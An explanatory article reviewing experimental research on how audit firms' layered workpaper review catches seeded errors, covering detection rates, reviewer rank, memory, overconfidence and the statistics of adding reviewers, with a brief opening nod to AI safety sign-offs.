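# Hierarchical review in audit firms: what experiments found, and what it implies for AI safety sign-offs

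## How audit review works and how experiments study it

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. People in their first years on the job do much of the detailed testing and write down what they did, saw and concluded. More senior colleagues then read that record, question it and approve it, usually at several levels, before the firm issues its opinion. Accountants call this "review". Since the 1980s researchers have studied it in experiments, often by planting mistakes in the record and counting how many a reviewer catches. AI developers use a similar arrangement when one group tests a model for dangerous capabilities and others approve a decision based on the write-up, so the audit findings are relevant to them too.

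The preparer does a piece of work and documents it in a workpaper, which records the procedures, evidence and conclusion for one part of the audit. The preparer passes it to the reviewer, a more senior person who checks the work and signs it off. The reviewer's written comments and questions are called review notes, and the preparer must resolve them.

### One workpaper on its way up

One test that firms give to entry-level auditors is the search for unrecorded liabilities. If a company receives goods in December but doesn't record the bill, its year-end debts look smaller than they are. To find such bills, a staff auditor checks payments above a set amount that the company made after year end, reading the invoice behind each one to work out which year the cost belongs to. If it belongs to the old year, the amount should appear in the year-end list of accounts payable. *Coaching Today’s Auditors*,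 a working paper built around an experiment, gives a fictional example in which a staff auditor, Sam, concludes that the company's payables are $194,318 too low. Because this exceeds the team's tolerable error of $150,000, Sam posts the difference to a summary of unadjusted differences, the running list of misstatements that the client has not corrected.

The audit senior, often two or three years into the job, reads the workpaper first. The senior compares Sam's table with the invoices and listings, writes review notes, waits for Sam to answer them or redo the work, and then signs. The manager reviews it next. According to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, the professional literature of the time advised seniors to look for mistakes in carrying out the work and managers to look for errors of judgment, but in practice both often checked everything.

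The engagement partner ranks above the manager and is responsible for the whole audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1201*, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, anyone who reviews work must evaluate whether the preparer performed and documented it, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner may delegate much of this review but remains responsible for it, and must still read enough to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports the opinion. All review must be finished before the firm releases its report. The standard ties the extent of supervision to the risk of misstatement and the skill of the person supervised. It does not set the number of layers between staff auditor and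 partner, so firms choose their own.

A signature on a workpaper shows fairly little. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the file must make clear who performed the work, who reviewed it and on what date. The file therefore shows that a manager reviewed a workpaper on a certain day, but not how closely the manager read it.

An engagement quality reviewer from outside the audit team must also approve the report before the firm can let the client use it. A reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* bars anyone who led either of the company's two preceding audits from the role, and bars the reviewer from making decisions for the team. The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and the team, reads selected documents and evaluates the significant judgments. The reviewer may give "concurring approval of issuance" only if, after a review done with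 due care, he or she knows of no significant deficiency in the audit.

*SQMS 2*, a quality standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), states explicitly that an engagement quality review is not meant to establish whether the entire audit complied with professional standards. The review is also a small part of the audit work. *Engagement Quality Review*, a PCAOB staff study of how AS 1220 had worked in practice, found that quality reviewers were getting involved earlier and spending more time than before, but the added hours were very small compared with an audit's total hours. The staff found some signs of better audits after the standard took effect but cautioned that their evidence was not causal.

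Sam's workpaper shows how detail is lost at higher levels of review. The $194,318 will go far up because it exceeds the tolerable error and the quality reviewer has to evaluate the team's significant judgments about uncorrected misstatements. The invoices probably won't go with it. If Sam overlooked a large payment when choosing which invoices to read, the senior can find the gap by going back to the list of payments. A partner who looks only at the summary of differences sees a total, which doesn't show what Sam left out.

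### What review is for, and what reviewers write

Audit firms use review to check that the opinion is right and that the file will stand up if an inspector or a court later asks how they reached it. They also use it to train junior auditors and evaluate their performance. A former senior manager at one of the four largest firms, who helped to code the data for *Coaching Today's Auditors*, ranked compliance with standards and firm method first, professional development second and performance evaluation third. These aims can conflict, because an auditor who will be appraised on a workpaper also has reason to make it persuasive.

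*Perspectives about audit review notes*, by Kindy and Udeh, reports that Roebuck and Trotman (1992) studied what reviewers ask for by sorting over three thousand review notes from 28 real audits into ten broad categories. Some categories cover requests that send the preparer back to the evidence, such as additional audit work or follow-up. Others cover requests about the write-up, such as better documentation or further explanation. The two kinds overlap, because a preparer who cannot explain a conclusion may discover that it was wrong.

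Reviewers and preparers describe review notes differently. *Audit roles and the review process* (Ater, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 215 auditors at the four largest firms and one other international firm: 25 partners, 33 senior managers, 30 managers, 75 seniors and 52 staff. Reviewers believed their notes dealt mainly with conclusions, but preparers reported receiving notes about both conclusions and documentation. Most people in both roles preferred to discuss notes face to face. Reviewers thought this was effective and good for learning, while preparers liked it mainly because it reduced back-and-forth. Preparers did not appear to recognise coaching as a main purpose of review.

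Kindy and Udeh asked 56 American auditors which types of note they had received. Thirty-five had received notes about the reviewer's own preferences and style, the most common answer. This is weaker evidence than a count of actual notes, because the respondents came from a paid online panel, answered from memory, and were asked only whether they had ever received each type, not how often.

Estimates of the time auditors spend on review vary widely. Bamber and Ramsay put it at more than 50% of an audit manager's time. *Coaching Today's Auditors*, drawing on later work, puts it at up to 30% for audit supervisors. About a fifth of that review time goes to coaching, which is at most about 6% of their working time. The two estimates cover different ranks and periods, and neither source explains how the time was measured. By either estimate, review is one of a supervising auditor's largest tasks.

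How a reviewer spends that time depends on the person and the setting. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, studied public-sector auditors and traced differences in review hours to the reviewer's style and attitude to detail, the size of the audited body, and time pressure. Gibbins and Trotman (2002), in *Audit Review*, surveyed managers about reviews they had already carried out. They propose that a manager's review depends on the manager's own approach and on what he or she expects of the client, the preparer and the partner. An experimenter can manipulate most of these factors.

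### Planting errors

Outsiders can rarely watch review happen, and even inside a firm nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real file, so they can't measure what share a reviewer caught. Researchers therefore write their own workpapers, put in errors they have chosen, called seeded errors, and give the workpapers to practising auditors to review. The detection rate is the share of seeded errors that a reviewer or team finds.

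Researchers divide errors into mechanical and conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a checkable slip, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied figure. A conceptual error is an error of judgment, such as choosing the wrong test or drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Sam made a mechanical error by switching the invoice details of two payments, which anyone can find by comparing the table with the invoices. Sam also made a conceptual error by failing to note that one expense should have been spread over two periods, which a reviewer can catch only by understanding the accounting. The third seeded error, a payment above the testing threshold that Sam left out of the sample, is harder to classify, because checking a list against a threshold is clerical work but the omission leaves evidence missing. Ramsay (1994) used the distinction to test whether seniors and managers catch different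 kinds of errors.

The experiment in *Coaching Today's Auditors* illustrates the method. The participants were 132 audit seniors from one international firm, who did the task during a training session. They had 33 months of audit experience on average, and 98% had reviewed workpapers before. They all received the same background on the client, Sam's workpaper, the list of accounts payable, the list of payments and several invoices. Only the description of Sam varied. Sam worked either in the reviewer's own office or in a foreign one, and was either likely or unlikely to return to the same client next year. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of the four combinations, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from the description. They then counted how many of the three errors each participant's review notes identified. The average was 1.17, a detection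 rate of 39%.

The description of Sam had little direct effect on how many errors reviewers found. They found an average of 1.11 errors when Sam was local and 1.22 when Sam was abroad, and 1.11 when Sam was likely to return and 1.23 when not. Two doctoral students with audit experience rated how much effort each reviewer put into coaching Sam in the notes, and reviewers with higher ratings found more errors (a correlation of 0.35). The researchers conclude that coaching improves detection, and that the descriptions affected detection indirectly by changing how much reviewers coached. They also tested statistically whether detection influenced coaching instead and found no support for that. But they randomly assigned only the description of Sam, not the amount of coaching, so the link between coaching and detection could have another explanation. Conscientious reviewers may simply write fuller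 notes and also find more errors, and those who coached more did take longer.

A detection rate measures hits, the seeded errors a reviewer flags, and should also be reported with a count of false alarms, the reviewer's objections to work that was correct. Someone who queried every line of Sam's workpaper would catch all three seeded errors but be useless as a reviewer, because Sam would spend days defending sound work. False alarms are hard to count when participants write free-form notes. One senior in the coaching experiment asked when a supplier's goods had arrived, since the shipping terms could change the answer. Because the senior asked a question and didn't claim there was an error, a scorer could fairly treat the note as either diligence or noise. The published measure in that study includes only hits.

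Other experiments also plant errors but vary or measure different things. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, focused on one kind of miss, in which an auditor accepts a client's innocent explanation when something is wrong. One of his experimental cues was an instruction to write review notes. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, compared reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. Both staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors, whether mechanical or conceptual.

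Researchers studying review form teams in two ways. In a nominal team, people work separately and the researcher pools their results. If one senior caught the switched invoices and a manager who never met her caught the switched invoices and the two-period expense, their nominal team found two of the three errors. In an interacting team, people work together, either in discussion or in sequence, with the manager reading what the senior wrote. Comparing the two separates the benefit of having more people check from the effect of contact between them. If an interacting team finds fewer errors than a nominal team of the same make-up, working together has made the team worse at finding errors.

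### Limits of the method

Experiments are the most common method in research on audit teams, partly because the alternatives are poor. In *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (2026), Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio collected 79 papers from 1999 to 2023, of which 35 used experiments. They attribute this to the psychological nature of the questions and the difficulty of getting data from firms. *Audit Engagement Review* works around the lack of firm data by using mistakes in published audit reports as a sign of weak review, but a faulty report is a very indirect measure of what a senior missed in a workpaper.

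These studies usually use a hypothetical client and a short case. Participants don't risk losing a client, facing an inspector or having to work with an offended preparer the next week. In the coaching experiment, one participant's notes included an instruction for Sam to inspect the team's workpapers on accruals and prepaid expenses, which a real reviewer could have opened but which were not in the packet. Samples are also small and come from few firms. Bamber and Ramsay drew 35 managers and 39 seniors from a single firm, so their results reflect that firm's training and habits.

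Preparers and reviewers also rarely interact in these experiments. Participants typically read a workpaper by a fictional preparer and write notes that no one will answer. *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (2007) is an exception, since it matched real preparers with reviewers to compare face-to-face review with remote electronic review. Many of the classic experiments predate electronic files, and only seven of the 79 papers that Cameran and colleagues collected deal with technology's impact.

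These weaknesses could bias the results in different directions. People in a review experiment probably suspect that the file contains errors, which should make them more alert than usual. They also lack the prior-year file, the other workpapers and a preparer to question, which should make them worse at finding errors. The 39% figure therefore describes how 132 seniors did on three particular errors, not the share of errors that audit firms catch. A difference between groups who reviewed the same workpaper under different conditions is more reliable, because both groups worked under the same artificial constraints, though its size could still change in a real audit.

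## Which errors reviewers find

A single reviewer usually misses at least half of the errors that researchers plant. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) reviewed earlier experiments, without pooling the data, and reported that detection rates rarely exceed 50%, even in highly simplified settings. They use the figure to argue that firms should also encourage auditors to report mistakes they notice after review is over, and their own experiment studied this kind of reporting.

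### How many errors one reviewer finds

For the simplified settings, Gold and colleagues cite Bamber and Ramsay (1997), Tan and Trotman (2003), and Asare and McDaniel's *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (1996). The 50% figure covers quite different kinds of miss. Asare and McDaniel, for example, distinguished a wrong decision about one sampled item from a wrong conclusion about the whole group of items.

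The summary also contains two figures from one study that seem to conflict. Gold and colleagues cite *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) for a detection rate below 50% in a more realistic setting, and for a rate of 75% among reviewers who specialised in the client's industry and were looking for errors common in it. Both can be right if the lower figure includes auditors working outside their industry, who did poorly.

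The 132 seniors in *Coaching Today's Auditors* fit the summary, finding an average of 39% of the three errors in the workpaper. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.00 errors, so some seniors found none and others found all three. The rate was much lower in Carrasco's (2016) *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, where accounting students with an average of seven or eight weeks of audit experience found about one error in eight.

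Averaging rates this far apart to describe a typical reviewer makes little sense. Researchers also have a reason to choose errors of medium difficulty, because an error that everyone or no one finds can't distinguish one group of reviewers from another. Choosing such errors keeps detection rates in experiments away from 0% and 100%, whatever the rates are in real files. Still, practising auditors regularly miss detectable errors.

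*Audit Engagement Review* found that, in real audits, mistakes in published audit reports tend to go with misstatements that companies later had to correct. These mistakes are often slips, but they got past everyone who read the report before the firm issued it. The link suggests that teams who let slips through also let more serious errors through.

### Rank and type of error

Reviewers of different ranks tend to miss different errors. In Ramsay's 1994 experiment, managers were better at finding conceptual errors and seniors were better at finding mechanical ones (as reported by Ballou and by Gold et al.). A mechanical error leaves a wrong number in the file, which someone can correct once they see it. A conceptual error, such as misreading a test result, may mean that the preparer never does the further work the result required.

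Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, made the same comparison one rank lower, asking staff auditors and seniors to review a hypothetical set of workpapers. Seniors were more accurate at identifying conceptual errors, and staff were more accurate at identifying mechanical ones. Combining these results with Ramsay's, Harding and Trotman describe a move towards a "more conceptual review template" as auditors rise from staff to senior to manager. The comparison mattered in practice because firms had begun to let staff auditors take part in review.

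They also formed nominal teams of two. A staff auditor paired with a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. To see why this can happen, suppose a file contains ten mechanical and ten conceptual errors. A staff auditor finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the conceptual ones, a senior does the reverse, and their misses are independent. Each finds nine errors alone, on average. Two seniors together find 8.4 conceptual errors but only 5.1 mechanical ones, for a total of 13.5, because the second senior mostly finds the same kind of error as the first. The mixed pair finds 7.2 of each kind, for a total of 14.4.

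The three-step progression combines two experiments, neither of which compared all three ranks on the same file. Researchers also can't assign rank at random. Firms promote some staff auditors and lose others, so managers may be better at finding conceptual errors because people who think that way get promoted, not because of anything they learned. These findings also show only the direction of the difference, and a firm that wants to drop a layer of review would need to know its size too.

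Junior reviewers can still find mechanical errors hard to spot. Carrasco planted five mechanical and three conceptual errors, and her students found about 10% of the mechanical ones and 17% of the conceptual ones. This doesn't contradict Harding and Trotman, who compared two ranks on the same errors. A comparison between error types depends on which errors the researcher wrote, and some of Carrasco's mechanical errors were easy to overlook, such as a missing sign-off by the preparer or a proposed adjustment with the debit and credit reversed.

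### Why the ranks differ

Managers may find more conceptual errors simply because they know more accounting. Ballou cites experiments in which reviewers thought of more alternative explanations than preparers did (Ismail and Trotman, 1994) and remembered more of the information that contradicted the preparer's conclusion (Libby and Trotman, 1993). The difference between seniors and managers also depends on familiar subject matter, since Owhoso and colleagues found it only when auditors worked within their industry specialisation. If rank alone determined what auditors looked for, the difference should have appeared outside their specialisation too.

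Knowledge doesn't explain the other half of the pattern well, because most managers once did the work of staff auditors and still know how to compare a table with an invoice. They may instead expect the senior to have done it already. The survey in *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review* supports this reading. It found that senior and manager reviewers differed in how extensively they reviewed, how they divided their time between forming an opinion and dealing with documentation, and what they thought the next level up would emphasise.

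Bamber and Ramsay found that reviewers told to concentrate on one kind of error took longer and made more errors than colleagues who looked for everything. Division of labour alone would predict the opposite. Perhaps checking for one kind of error helps reviewers notice the other. A senior who compares Sam's table with the invoices to check the amounts may also notice that a cost covers two periods.

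The remaining possible explanation is limited attention. A reviewer has to follow the preparer's reasoning, judge the evidence, check that the document is legible and consistent, and fit it into the rest of the audit. Ballou reports that Bamber, Bamber and Bylinski (1988) found that reviewers spend much of their mental effort on reading and understanding the findings. A manager who is wondering whether Sam chose the right test has less attention left for checking whether Sam copied the figures correctly. This would explain how reviewers can miss errors they are able to recognise.

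Experience has mixed effects, which also counts against the simple idea that more knowledge leads reviewers to find more errors. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors with more months in auditing or more general reviewing experience found more errors. But those who had reviewed this particular test before found fewer than otherwise similar colleagues who hadn't. The researchers suggest that familiarity made them overconfident. The result is fragile because the three measures of experience overlap and together explain only a small part of the variation in errors found.

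There is good evidence that knowledge explains how well reviewers find conceptual errors. For mechanical errors, expectations and attention seem more plausible explanations, but the experiments don't separate the two cleanly. A researcher could separate them by giving managers the same file and telling half that a senior had already checked it and the other half that nobody had. If the managers who believed they were first found more mechanical errors, expectations would be part of the cause.

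### Misremembered evidence and misplaced confidence

Many errors show up only when someone connects two documents, for example when a bill in Sam's workpaper also appears in the file on accrued expenses. Reviewers can read every page and still miss these errors, because they may read the two documents hours or days apart and have to rely on memory to connect them.

Ballou summarises two experiments on how this memory fails. Moeckel (1990) found that less experienced auditors often failed to connect pieces of information they had received separately. More experienced auditors instead altered what they remembered to fit what they already knew. Moeckel and Plumlee (1989) asked auditors to recognise evidence from workpapers they had reviewed earlier. Some auditors confused their own inferences with evidence they had seen, and were often as confident in these false recognitions as in accurate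 ones.

The second mistake is more dangerous in a review. Suppose a senior reads that Sam tested payments after year end and reasonably infers that Sam checked when the goods arrived. A day later, the senior wrongly remembers seeing the delivery dates in the file, sees no reason to look again, and signs off on evidence that no one collected.

Later work suggests that the problem is smaller where the stakes are higher. In *The effects of audit risk and information importance on auditor memory* (Sprinkle and Tubbs, 1998), auditors reviewed the workpapers for two accounts. Twenty-four hours later they had to recognise which items had been in the workpapers and say how willing they were to rely on their memory of each. They remembered more accurately when the account was risky and when the item was important. They were less willing to rely on their memory of important items, and more likely to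 go back to the file when their memory was worse, so auditors have some sense of when to check. But they were no less willing to rely on memory when the account was riskier, although a false memory about a risky account could do the most harm.

Reviewers are also poorly calibrated when they judge errors. A well-calibrated person's confidence matches their accuracy, so judgments made with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. Harding and colleagues found that reviewers were overconfident, and that their overconfidence did not differ between staff and seniors or between mechanical and conceptual errors. The similarity across error types is surprising because staff auditors are better than seniors at mechanical errors and might be expected to judge their own work on those errors better too. A manager settling a disagreement between a staff auditor and a senior therefore learns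 little from which of them sounds more certain.

Confidence was no better a guide in two other experiments. In *Audit Judgment Confidence*, Pincus (1991) had 114 auditors choose what information to look at and decide whether a set of accounts based on a real client was fairly presented. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy. Ballou gave reviewers a workpaper that none of them should have accepted and asked how confident they were in their assessments. Their confidence was generally unrelated to how favourably they judged the workpaper. He took this as a sign that they weren't guessing, but it also means that those who were most wrong felt about as sure as the rest.

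### What improved reviewers' performance

Large audit firms now send much of their basic testing to service centres, which by one 2011 estimate did as much as 20% of core audit work in some cases. New auditors may therefore have to review kinds of tests they have never carried out. Carrasco tested whether this makes their reviews worse. Half of her students first prepared a workpaper on one company's investments, while the other half first reviewed a finished version of the same workpaper with no planted errors. All of them then reviewed a similar workpaper for a second company, which contained eight errors. Carrasco also varied whether students worked alone or in a room with someone playing an audit manager, who was busy with other work. The students knew that the manager would not review theirs.

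The average number of errors found in the second workpaper, for the 67 students whose results Carrasco analysed, was as follows.

| First task | Manager in the room | Students | Mechanical errors (of 5) | Conceptual errors (of 3) | All errors (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | No | 18 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Reviewed | Yes | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Prepared | No | 19 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
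| Prepared | Yes | 14 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

(The averages in the bottom row don't quite add up in the original, but the discrepancy is small.)

Preparing first helped only with mechanical errors, and only when the manager was in the room. Students who prepared first and then worked alone found slightly fewer errors than anyone else. Over all eight errors, preparing first made no significant difference by itself. Carrasco's explanation is that people concentrate harder when a senior person is present, which helps on a task they already know how to do. If so, neither knowledge nor attention helps much without the other. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the 14 students in the bottom row account for nearly half of the mechanical errors found, and even they missed about four out of five errors overall.

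The order in which a reviewer reads the file may matter too. Ballou reports that Phillips (1996) found reviewers were best at spotting misstatements on debatable accounting questions when they looked at high-risk accounts early. Phillips argued that a reviewer who knows about the difficult account from the start can recognise relevant evidence in the routine accounts that follow.

Ballou's own experiment tested a memory aid. Seniors and managers from two international firms reviewed a workpaper whose preparer had found an unexplained difference between an account balance and what the auditors expected, and had accepted the client's innocent explanation on too little evidence. The aid was a page of general guidance on evaluating this kind of work, meant to help reviewers organise what they had to consider and so free attention for other possible explanations. Some reviewers received the aid,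 some had to write review notes, and others did both or neither.

Instead of counting the errors reviewers found, Ballou added up each reviewer's answers to four questions on 100-point scales, including how likely the reviewer was to sign off the workpaper and whether the preparer had gathered enough evidence. A higher total meant the reviewer was more willing to accept work that should have failed. The average was 229 for reviewers who had no guidance and wrote no notes, 199 for those who only had the guidance, 239 for those who only wrote notes, and 232 for those who had the guidance and wrote notes. Ballou concludes that the guidance reduced the risk of wrongly accepting the explanation and that writing notes increased it.

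The evidence against writing notes is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Writing notes raised the average score by about 10 points, but standard deviations within the groups were roughly 54 to 75, and no group had more than 22 people. The content of the notes is more informative than the scores. In only seven of the 38 sets did the reviewer challenge the client's explanation or raise another that the preparer had not ruled out. In the rest, reviewers commented on documentation or asked for more work to support the explanation already in the file. Three of the seven came from the 19 reviewers who also had the guidance, although that guidance was to consider other explanations.

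Writing up evidence may take attention away from it. *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel, 2002) compared auditors who filled in a prepared checklist with auditors who wrote up the evidence in their own words. The checklist users finished faster and later recognised more of the evidence, but the two groups' risk assessments did not differ.

Reviewers in real audits normally have to write notes, so a firm considering Ballou's guidance should compare the two groups that wrote them. In those groups, the guidance lowered the average from 239 to 232, much less than the 30-point drop among reviewers who didn't have to write notes. Even reviewers who had only the guidance put their likelihood of signing off the faulty workpaper at 52 out of 100.

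## What a second reviewer adds

Audit firms have a second reviewer check the same work because a single reviewer misses so many errors. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how often both miss the same errors, and on whether either works differently because of the other.

### The statistics of pooling

Some audit judgments are numbers, such as an estimate of how far a client has understated its payables. If several auditors estimate the same amount, averaging their answers removes part of the error. The variance, written s², measures how widely individual estimates scatter around the auditors' common average. The correlation, r, measures how far two auditors' deviations go together. It is 0 if one auditor's deviation gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always deviate in the same way. The average of n estimates has a variance of

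s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n estimates, which is ns², from the auditors' own scatter, plus rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of auditors. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n². If r is 0, a second auditor halves the variance of the average. If r is 0.4, a second auditor cuts it by only 30%, a third brings the total cut to 40%, and no number of auditors can cut it by more than 60%.

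Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the auditors share. Suppose Sam's client has understated its payables by $200,000, but auditors' estimates average $170,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000, because the client's list of payments is incomplete. One auditor's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then $50,000. Averaging two independent estimates reduces it to about $41,000, or to about $45,000 if the estimates correlate at 0.4. The average of a hundred independent estimates would still be about $30,000 too low. Averages from separate groups of a hundred would also be close to one another, which might make the wrong figure look well supported.

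The same reasoning applies to finding errors. If two reviewers each find 50% of the errors and their misses are independent, the second finds half of what the first missed, and together they find 75%. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss an error is q² + rq(1 − q), where q is the chance that either one misses it. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.4, this comes to 0.25 + 0.10, or 35%, so the pair finds 65%. The second reviewer is as good as before but now finds only 30% of what the first missed. (The 0.4 is an illustration, not a measurement of real auditors.)

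Reviewers who never meet can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors in a file are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. One reviewer finds 50% of the errors on average, but extra reviewers add less than they would if each had a 50% chance of finding every error.

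| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% |

After two reviewers have read the mixed file, 94% of the errors left in it are hard ones. A third reviewer with the same strengths finds another 8% of the original errors, while one who finds 50% of hard errors but only 20% of easy ones finds another 16%, despite being worse than the others when working alone. A firm adding a reviewer to a chain should therefore look for someone who finds what the others miss, who may not be the best individual reviewer. This fits Harding and Trotman's finding that a staff auditor and a senior did better together than two seniors.

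Pooling reviewers' objections also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the sound items in a file, two independent reviewers will between them object to 19%. Acting only on objections that both raise would cut false alarms to 1%, but if each reviewer finds half the errors, the firm would then catch only a quarter of them. Firms normally require the preparer to resolve every note, so they accept the extra false alarms in return for finding more errors.

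### Whether the second person needs to be a manager

In early experiments, review had the benefits expected from pooling judgments. *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments* (Trotman and Yetton, 1985) found that review reduced the variance of auditors' judgments, and *The Review Process and the Accuracy of Auditor Judgments* (Trotman, 1985) found that it also made them more accurate. But a senior and a reviewing manager did no better than two seniors working together. This suggests that the reviewer's rank contributed little to the gain, which came from having a second person.

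Accuracy is the more important of the two results. Auditors who all defer to the same wrong answer have no variance, so a firm can't conclude that its reviewers are right more often because they agree more often. Trotman asked auditors to evaluate internal controls, the checks that a client runs on its own records. He chose a complex task because earlier research had found that complexity makes judgments more biased, and he wanted to know whether groups and review would reduce the bias. Reducing bias is a harder test of review than reducing variance, which averaging alone would do.

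The comparison with two seniors doesn't show that a firm can do without managers. Finding no difference between two arrangements doesn't establish that they are equal, especially in experiments with few participants. Discussion between two seniors also differs from a manager's review of a finished workpaper, and it may offset the seniors' lack of experience. Most importantly, rating a client's controls is a different task from finding errors, where reviewers of different ranks tend to miss different things. Two seniors may rate controls as well as a senior and a manager do and still miss more conceptual errors.

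### Remembering the evidence against a conclusion

Besides averaging out the preparer's mistakes, a reviewer might remember evidence that the preparer has forgotten. People who have reached a conclusion tend to remember the evidence that supports it, and a preparer has usually reached one before the workpaper is reviewed. Libby and Trotman (1993), in *The review process as a control for differential recall of evidence*, found that reviewers remembered more of the evidence against the preparer's conclusion than preparers did. If Sam has decided that the payables are nearly complete, Sam may remember the invoices that belonged to the new year and forget a doubtful one, which a reviewer with no stake in Sam's conclusion is more likely to remember.

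A reviewer who recalls evidence the preparer neglected could counter the preparer's particular bias, whereas averaging judgments can't remove bias if everyone errs in the same direction. But the reviewer can remember only evidence that reached the workpaper. If Sam never wrote down the doubtful invoice, the reviewer can't recall it. A reviewer who does remember contrary evidence also may not act on it.

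Ismail and Trotman also found that reviewers think of more alternative explanations than preparers do. This is useful when a client's profit margin rises for no clear reason, because an auditor who never thinks of a recording error will not look for one. But thinking of alternatives when asked for them in an experiment is easier than raising one unprompted in a review. In Ballou's experiment, reviewers had to decide for themselves what to write, and most never challenged the client's explanation.

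It is less clear that reviewers can correct a bias caused by the order of the evidence. When auditors judge a short series of mixed findings, they can give too much weight to the ones they saw last. An auditor who reads two reassuring findings about a client's controls and then two worrying ones may rate the controls lower than a colleague who reads the same four in reverse. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced this effect when auditors made their own judgments. They found only weak evidence that experience mattered when an auditor reviewed a subordinate's judgment that already contained the effect. Experienced auditors may therefore be better at avoiding the mistake themselves than at correcting it in someone else's work.

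Reading order could also lead a preparer and a reviewer to make some of the same mistakes. A reviewer who reads a workpaper from top to bottom sees the evidence in the order the preparer set it out. If both give too much weight to the last items, the reviewer's judgment repeats the preparer's bias. A reviewer could start from a different place in the file without extra work, though Messier and Tubbs's results don't establish that this would help.

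### When the first answer gets in the way

Reviewers nearly always see someone else's answer before they form their own. Johnstone, Biggs and Bedard (1996), in *Framing Effects and Output Interference in a Concurring Partner Review Context*, argue that seeing it first can stop them from thinking of alternatives. A concurring partner was a second partner who had to check an audit before the firm issued its opinion, much as an engagement quality reviewer does today. Psychologists use "output interference" to mean that a person's first ideas make it harder to think of others.

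The effect first appeared in experiments on memory. Slamecka (1968) showed people a list of words and then gave some of the people part of the list as a reminder. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who had no reminder. One explanation is that people search memory by association, so each cue leads them to things closely related to it and makes them less likely to reach anything else. Frederick (1991) found that giving participants part of a list of internal controls likewise made them worse at recalling the rest.

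Church and Schneider (1993) studied a situation closer to review. They asked auditors to explain a change in a client's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. Some auditors first received a superior's suggestion that the cause was an error in recording either sales or purchases. Johnstone and colleagues report that these auditors thought of fewer other explanations from the same part of the accounts, such as a different kind of sales error, than auditors who had received no suggestion.

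This is compatible with Ismail and Trotman's result. They compared reviewers with preparers, while Church and Schneider compared auditors who had received a suggestion with auditors who hadn't. A reviewer can think of more explanations than the preparer but fewer than they would have if the preparer's answer had been hidden. Church and Schneider's finding may apply less to review, because their suggestion came from a superior, while a reviewer usually reads a subordinate's work and may feel freer to ignore it. But if the interference happens in memory, the rank of the person who made the suggestion may matter little.

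Johnstone and colleagues apply this to the different ways firms then used concurring partners. Some firms had the engagement partner and concurring partner discuss the main decisions throughout the audit. Others had the concurring partner look at the hardest questions more independently, with limited contact. Others kept the concurring partner out of the planning and the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, favoured an independent and "almost adversarial" partner. It had sanctioned concurring partners for relying on conversations with the engagement partner and for not examining workpapers in detail.

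Even when the two partners are kept apart, the concurring partner's thinking can depend heavily on the engagement partner's decision, because the file under review contains it. The engagement partner can avoid this by presenting only the facts and asking the colleague to think the question through before hearing any opinion. This can work even when the two partners work closely together.

Withholding the engagement partner's answer can slow the review. If that answer is right, a concurring partner who concentrates on it reaches the same result sooner. If it is wrong, the review saves time only by missing the error, and because auditors rarely get feedback, they may never find out. A firm can't tell in advance which case it is in, so it would make sense to ask for a separate opinion on the few questions where a mistake would be serious, and to let reviewers start from the preparer's answer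 elsewhere.

The evidence for this is indirect. Johnstone and colleagues draw mostly on experiments about memory and generating explanations, and they acknowledge that experience might protect partners.

### Dividing the work between layers

Seniors tend to find more mechanical errors and managers more conceptual ones, and the professional literature advised firms to have each concentrate on what they do best. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found that reviewers who specialised in this way were significantly less accurate than those who looked for all errors. They had 35 managers and 39 seniors review a realistic set of workpapers, with half assigned to look for only one kind of error, mechanical for seniors and conceptual for managers.

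A second paper, published by Bamber and Ramsay in 2000, reported that specialised reviewers also took longer. The two samples have the same numbers of managers and seniors, so the papers probably report the same experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

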